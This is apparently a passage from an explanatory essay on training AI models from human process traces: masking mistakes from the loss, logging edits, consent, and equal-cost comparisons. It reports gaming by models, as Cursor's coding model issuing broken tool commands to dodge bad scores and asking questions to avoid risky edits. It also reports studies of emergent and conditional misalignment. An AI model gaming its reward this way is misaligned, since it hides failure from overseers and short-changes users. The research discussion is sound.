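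People's mistakes can still help train a robot if they are much faster to collect than the robot's own. For *EgoRecovery* (2026), people staged failures and recorded their repairs from a first-person view. This produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operating a robot. Training on both these and robot recordings led to better recovery than training on robot recordings alone.

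### Leaving the mistake out of the loss

A model that imitates an example with a mistake in it may learn the mistake too. To prevent this, developers can leave the mistake out of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to token yₜ after the request x and the earlier tokens. The developer sets mₜ to 0 for tokens in the mistake and 1 for the rest. The model still receives the mistake as context, so it can learn to respond to the mistake without being trained to make it. From Maya's log, it could learn to delete a threat already on the screen without learning to type one.

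Training on repaired maths solutions, rescued computer tasks and safety recovery examples used this approach. Hu and colleagues did something similar with their robot. When a person had to intervene, they trained the robot on the person's movements and discarded its own.

It can be hard to tell which steps to leave out of training. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trains agents to fix software and excludes steps that produced an error message, which improved performance by more than two percentage points. The method keeps steps where the error came from reproducing a bug or running tests, because a good programmer may do the same. It could also miss real mistakes, since an agent can misunderstand a bug without triggering an error message.

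In the experiment with artificial maths mistakes, leaving the mistakes out of the loss was unnecessary. On the hardest problems in one version, accuracy was 94.5% when the mistakes counted towards the loss and 93.2% when they didn't. Those mistakes were random, and a marker always followed them. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), however, argues that training agents that analyse satellite images on complete records brings their use of tools closer to the examples, but may also lead them to copy the errors. Leaving the errors out puts more emphasis on recovery.

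A developer can keep a record of a model's mistakes without training the model to imitate them. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) treats saving a robot's recovery and choosing which parts to imitate as separate decisions, so the developer can change the selection later.

### Labelling the mistake

Developers can also label mistakes so that a model can tell them apart from good actions. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's system for training agents to use phone apps. The system saves a score and an explanation for each action, and notes whether a stronger model took over. These records show what went wrong, why, and how to fix it.

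A model can learn to mark its own errors. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that has started an unsafe answer writes a reset marker and begins again, and software removes the first attempt before the user sees the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes markers that identify the kind of problem and how far back to go, so that the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole answer.

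### Bad examples that spread

Training a model on mistakes in one area can make it behave badly in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in a single area, such as medicine, and it then also behaved badly in response to unrelated questions. When they mixed good and bad advice, the effect depended on the proportion that was bad. In a separate test, they trained a model on insecure code, and the resulting misalignment disappeared after further training on 200 harmless examples.

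Those models learned to give bad answers as if they were good ones, from examples that included no corrections. The experiments therefore don't show that training on mistakes followed by corrections has the same effect, especially if the mistakes don't count towards the loss. But they are a good reason to check a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks after training it on mistakes.

Correcting bad examples may be better than removing them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes an experiment with a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations. The researchers selected a quarter of the bad answers and either deleted them or replaced them with correct ones. The paper reports that replacing them reduced the broader misbehaviour more than deleting them did. Paraphrasing the bad advice had no clear benefit, so the correct content seems to have mattered. But because the corrected answers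 replaced the bad ones, the experiment didn't test whether a model benefits from seeing a mistake alongside its repair.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds to each bad example an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. The model can then associate that behaviour with the instruction, which the developer removes before people use the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that the behaviour can return if someone restores or paraphrases the instruction.

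Misbehaviour can also return without an obvious cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, each with an instruction describing the model as malicious and evil. The model later misbehaved under several other instructions that mentioned neither malice nor insecure code. The same instructions didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

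*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests preparing a model at an earlier stage of training. After later training on risky advice, the prepared model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time in that area, compared with 49% without the preparation. In other areas, the rates were 17% and 41%. Inoculation prompting worked better in the original area and about equally well elsewhere. Labels can therefore help a model separate good behaviour from bad, but a developer can't assume they will do so in every situation.

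### Recovering without learning why

In all these experiments, the developers had already decided what counted as success. The shirt had to end up on the rack, the maths answer had to be correct, or the reply had to be safe. A model can get better at reaching such an outcome without learning why anyone wants it.

Even a successful repair may not be what the person wanted. Xie and colleagues checked whether each rescued computer task passed its tests, and they also removed rescues that had broken the task's rules. They needed both checks because an agent could get the required result in a way that the instructions prohibited.

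Researchers could test whether a model has learned the goal by changing the situation so that the usual repair no longer makes sense. The robot that packs takeaway boxes learns to try again when the burger slips off its spatula. If the burger falls on the floor, an operator who wants the customer to have an edible lunch would throw it away, but a robot that has learned only to retry might pick it up and put it in the box.

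## What to record, and what it costs

When an operator throws away a burger that fell on the floor, a log of their arm movements doesn't show why. Whoever collects training data has to decide in advance what to save, because nobody can recover a deleted sentence or an unspoken reason from the finished work.

Suppose Maya lets her email program save everything while she writes to her colleague with a model's help. The record might look like this.

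| Time | What happened | Who typed it | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Asks for an email requesting the figures by Friday | Maya | Maya |
| 0:06 | Writes a draft that calls the figures "overdue" | Model | Unclear |
| 0:15 | Deletes "overdue" | Maya | Maya |
| 0:18 | Undoes the deletion | Maya | Maya |
| 0:49 | Deletes "overdue" again | Maya | Maya |
| 1:05 | Asks for a friendlier tone | Maya | Maya |
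| 1:09 | Changes "Please send" to "Could you send" | Model | Maya |
| 1:40 | Changes "Friday" to "Monday" | Maya | Maya |
| 1:46 | Adds a private note: "He's on leave on Friday" | Maya | Maya |

### Which events, and how finely

If the program had saved only the draft and the final email, Maya's deletion of "overdue" would look like any other. The undo shows that she hesitated. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, people reverse a choice more often when the two options are close in value, so a developer should probably treat this deletion as a weak preference.

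The program doesn't have to save pauses separately, because anyone can calculate them from the times. Saving the times also lets researchers decide what counts as a pause. A two-second limit, for example, may be too short for a slow typist.

When someone asks a model to try again, the record should include the rejected answer and any change to the request. If the person repeats the request word for word, the problem was probably the answer. If they add a detail, the original request may have been incomplete.

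Discarding events that look like junk can be a mistake. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model had tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures.

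A collector also has to choose how often to save. Le and colleagues saved the text before and after each small change, along with the time and the author. Records this detailed are hard to read. Zhou and colleagues note that a single writing session can contain more than a hundred stages, even after software has grouped the keystrokes.

Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, used coarser records from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program. Their traces contain the version of the program that a student had each time they ran it. Running a program is a natural point to save, because the student has decided that this version is worth testing. The 3.8 million traces take up 248 gigabytes, or about 65 kilobytes each, so storage is unlikely to be the main expense. (Video or frequent screenshots would take far more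 space.)

A collector can remove detail from a record later, but can't add detail that was never saved. A program that saved only sent emails would not keep the threat Maya deleted. Maya would be relieved, but someone studying her goals would lose useful evidence.

### Who made the change, and who wanted it

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The data show whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code that the developer finally saved to the project.

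Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived to that point. People deleted most of the rest, and agents overwrote 8.1% themselves, typically because the user had objected and told them to rewrite it, according to Baumann and colleagues. A log that attributes the new lines only to the agent therefore omits the user's correction.

This is why Maya's record has separate columns for who typed a change and who wanted it. She never typed "Could you", but she asked for a friendlier tone, so those words are evidence of what she wants, though weaker than if she had typed them, since she might have accepted many other friendly openings.

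### Repairing an error or changing one's mind

Maya's last change is the easiest to misread. Friday was the right deadline when she asked for it, and she changed it to Monday because she learned something new. If the record contains no note of this, a developer might pair the two versions and train a model to prefer Monday deadlines.

A collector can separate these cases by asking, "When you made the first version, was it what you wanted?" If Maya says no, she repaired an error. If she says yes, she changed her mind. In that case, the record should keep both versions, mark each as correct when she made it, and include whatever happened in between, and the developer shouldn't use the two versions as a preference pair.

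Whether Maya's goal changed depends on how she would describe it. If she wanted the figures on Friday, she gave up her goal, but if she wanted them as soon as her colleague could reasonably send them, she only changed her plan. Asking people to state their goal in a sentence before they start helps give the labels "goal", "plan" and "slip" a definite meaning.

Labels should also be kept separate from events. "Maya corrected a slip" is somebody's interpretation of the deletion at 0:49, and the record should show whose it is and when they made it. Outsiders often fail to recognise a slip, so they need the option of answering "unclear". Asking Maya about one or two changes that altered the meaning would take seconds and might be more reliable, provided that nobody suggests an answer first.

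*SWE-chat* has labels for some of this. A language model classified users' objections as corrections, rejections or reports of failure. It also classified whole sessions and distinguished "expert nitpickers", who correct the agent while keeping a stable goal, from "mind changers", who redirect it partway through. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. But a session label doesn't identify the message where the goal changed, and a developer would need to know that to avoid training on a false preference.

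### What companies keep now

Companies already collect many of these events. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, for training if users are on free or individual paid plans and haven't opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Business customers are exempt.

GitHub's list of data it may collect includes suggestions that a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, how users move between files, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and says that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. The list doesn't include the reason someone modified a suggestion, though people may explain it in chat or comments.

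Anthropic (2025) asked users of its consumer products whether it could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. If they agree, the company keeps the data for five years. It also keeps thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, with the associated data, for the same period.

Cursor converts behaviour directly into rewards. It checks, for example, whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. Compared with the existing version, a new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

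These are useful measures of whether the product improved, but an edit can persist because nobody read it. The measures created another loophole. Since the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Edits became steadily rarer until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Researchers outside these companies depend on what developers choose to share. For *SWE-chat*, developers installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they save. The logs contain requests, agents' replies, commands and changes to files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions exported with SpecStory, a tool for saving chat histories, which the researchers found by searching public code repositories.

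Such logs include what people sent to the agent but omit what they deleted before sending. They also omit work done before and after the session, so it is hard to know how much human time the code took.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta went further in April 2026, when it told US staff that software called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes internal memos that Reuters saw. According to one, Meta's models struggled with basic actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

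That purpose concerns skill, but Meta also wanted to learn from corrections. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Meta said that it wouldn't use the recordings to assess anyone's performance and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. It was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting in May.

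Employees could not opt out at first. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried the software would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to end the programme. The software also drained laptop batteries and sharply increased people's home internet use, according to a Meta memo that TechCentral.ie describes.

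In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, but The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo gave no criteria for exemptions. The petitioners still wanted the company to scrap the programme. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 22 June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). Business Standard reported in September that the programme was still suspended, and that Meta had said participation would be optional if it returned. The company hasn't said whether it used any of the data to train a model.

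### Consent for text that nobody was meant to read

Maya deleted her threat so that nobody would see it. If she agrees to share "her emails" for training, she may not realise that this includes text she deleted. A consent form for process traces should therefore say that deleted text is included and show an example.

The record also includes other people. Meta installed its software only on computers in the United States, but the software could still capture messages from colleagues elsewhere. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that this raised questions about compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Meta said it had told staff outside the US about this possibility. Informing people does not get their consent, and an employee may not feel free to refuse even when the employer asks for it.

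Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that California recently passed four laws on automation in the workplace.

Software can remove some private information. Baumann and colleagues used one program to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses from *SWE-chat*, and another to remove passwords and other credentials. But a program designed to find names and numbers may miss a sensitive message such as "Friday, or I take it to your manager."

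Maya could review her own log and remove whatever she doesn't want to share. She would probably remove the threat first, so the people who review their logs most carefully may share the fewest mistakes. Leaving a marker where she removed a passage would partly solve this, because a developer would at least know that the record is incomplete.

Collectors can also record less. To teach a model to use dropdown menus, Meta needed clicks and the contents of menus, but not the words in private messages. A system could replace typed letters with a placeholder and keep only the keyboard shortcuts. This wouldn't work for someone studying why Maya softened an email, because they would need to see the words she changed.

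### Watched, silent and assisted users

People may act differently when they know they are being recorded. Some may take extra steps to make their goals clear, as the teachers did in the experiments by Ho and colleagues. An employee who worries about being judged might instead hide her uncertainty. If Maya knows that her program saves deletions, she may compose the threat in her head, and the log will contain only a long pause.

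A collector could measure whether recording changes how people work by getting permission to record at random times and telling people when recording is on. The process is only captured in the recorded sessions, but the collector can compare the finished work and the time taken across both kinds of session. If people work more slowly or write more cautious emails while being recorded, the traces don't represent their ordinary behaviour. Letting people pause the recording protects them, but it leaves sensitive tasks out of the data.

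Volunteers differ from other users too. In *SWE-chat*, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, objected to or interrupted the agent's work in 50.2% of turns. Jin and colleagues found far fewer retries and revisions in ThoughtTrace. The two studies use different definitions and cover different tasks, but developers who agree to publish their coding sessions are also early adopters who may be unusually exacting.

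When people don't object to an agent's work, the record should show whether they looked at it. Users kept 65.0% of an agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher figure could mean the code was better or people checked it less. Recording whether someone opened a file before accepting it would help distinguish these cases.

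If a model wrote most of the work, even a complete record may contain little of the person's own style. Agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41.1% of *SWE-chat* sessions. Someone who wants to teach a model a developer's habits should use the lines the developer typed, and preferably some projects done without AI help. The same applies to prose that people edited from a model's draft.

### A test at equal cost

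Collecting traces takes people's time and reduces their privacy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off between how rich feedback is and how efficiently people can give it. Corrections, for example, take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. A fair comparison therefore has to allow the same amount of human time for each kind of data, not the same number of examples.

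Researchers could ask people to write work emails and later have each person choose between two drafts for each of several new situations. A model would predict these choices from one of four kinds of record:

- the final email
- the draft and the final email
- the full trace
- the final email and a stated reason

Some of the new situations should separate the goal from the habit, such as one where Maya has learned that threats work well on this colleague. The researchers should also give the model traces from the wrong person as a control, to check whether any extra text improves its predictions.

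All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the predictions start at 50%, which is guessing, and improve according to

accuracy = 1 − 0.5 × exp(−v × n)

where v is the value of one example and n is the number of examples. The minutes are the time people spend beyond writing the email, such as checking the record for private information, labelling changes or giving a reason.

| Record | v | Minutes per example | Accuracy after 10 examples | Examples in one hour | Accuracy after one hour |
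|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final email | 0.02 | 2 | 59% | 30 | 73% |
| Draft and final | 0.04 | 3 | 66% | 20 | 78% |
| Full trace | 0.07 | 10 | 75% | 6 | 67% |
| Final and reason | 0.06 | 3 | 73% | 20 | 85% |

The trace is best when there are ten examples of each type of record, but worst when each type gets one hour of human time, because people can process only six traces in that hour. The stated reason here provides almost as much information as the trace in less than a third of the time.

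The result depends on what the collector has to pay for. If software could cut the checking and labelling to less than 3.5 minutes per trace, traces would be better per hour as well. They would also be better per hour if the collector had to pay people to do the writing and each piece took more than 39 minutes. Ten more minutes matter little when an example already takes an hour, so traces make most sense for long, expensive tasks. For short emails that people write anyway, a collector would do better to ask for a reason.

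### The closest published comparisons

No published study seems to have run this test with all four kinds of record. The Pencil Code research comes closest. Ross and colleagues trained some language models on students' full traces and others on only the last program in each trace. They then asked the models to write the program a given student would produce for a given assignment.

They also trimmed the traces to match the amount of text in the final programs. With a billion-parameter model, the trimmed traces gave slightly better predictions than the final programs did. On a measure of overlap with the student's real program, where 1 is a perfect match, the traces scored 0.284 and the final programs 0.262. For students who weren't in the training data, the scores were 0.276 and 0.246.

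But matching the amount of text doesn't match the human time spent. The website saved the traces automatically, so a full trace took a student no longer to produce than a final program did. Using all the traces is therefore a fairer comparison of what students' time yields. In that comparison, a smaller model trained on traces predicted the final programs of familiar students on familiar assignments about as well as one trained on final programs. It was clearly better at capturing students' habits, such as how often they backtracked.

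The study also didn't test what the students wanted. Ross and colleagues treated each student's last program as the goal and counted any edit that moved away from it as backtracking. A student who gives up on a snowman halfway through ends with a program she didn't want. If another student switches from a snowman to a rose, her earlier edits may look like backtracking even though she was working steadily towards the snowman.

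Other studies have measured human time without comparing traces. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) plots the performance of game-playing agents against hours of human effort, counting 750 comparisons as an hour and adding the time spent on demonstrations. In the racing game *Enduro*, more feedback raised the score only when the agent was trained without demonstrations, because the agent could easily beat the demonstrator.

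*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) also held labelling time constant. People labelled whole groups of similar situations on a map instead of comparing them one pair at a time. In some simple simulated tasks, this produced much better agents.

The effort that explanations require is less clear. *Tell me why* (2024) found that an agent learned faster when the feedback also marked which parts of an attempt were better or worse. The researchers expect this marking to take more mental effort per label but less human interaction overall. But software supplied the labels, so the experiment couldn't measure how tiring people would find the work.

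*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) measured effort. Twelve people answered a robot's questions about which behaviour they preferred, and another 12 corrected the robot by moving its arm. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the corrections, with no evidence that the questions required more mental work. Effort ratings like these could supplement a count of minutes, since ten minutes of pushing a robot arm may be more tiring than ten minutes of clicking.

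### Which data for which purpose

Until someone runs the full test, collectors have to choose on weaker evidence. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each purpose.

| What the model should learn | What to collect first | What else to record | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | The draft, the final version and a short reason | The goal before starting, any change of mind, and choices in new situations | Treating an exception or new information as a lasting preference |
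| A skill | Full traces that include failures and recoveries | Which steps were mistakes, so that training can leave them out | Teaching the model to make the mistakes |
| A style | Work the person did without AI | Who wrote each part of any AI-assisted work | Copying the style of an earlier model |
| A standard of correctness | Finished work that an expert or a test has checked | Common errors with their corrections, and the rule or fact behind each | Treating a reviewer's taste as a rule |
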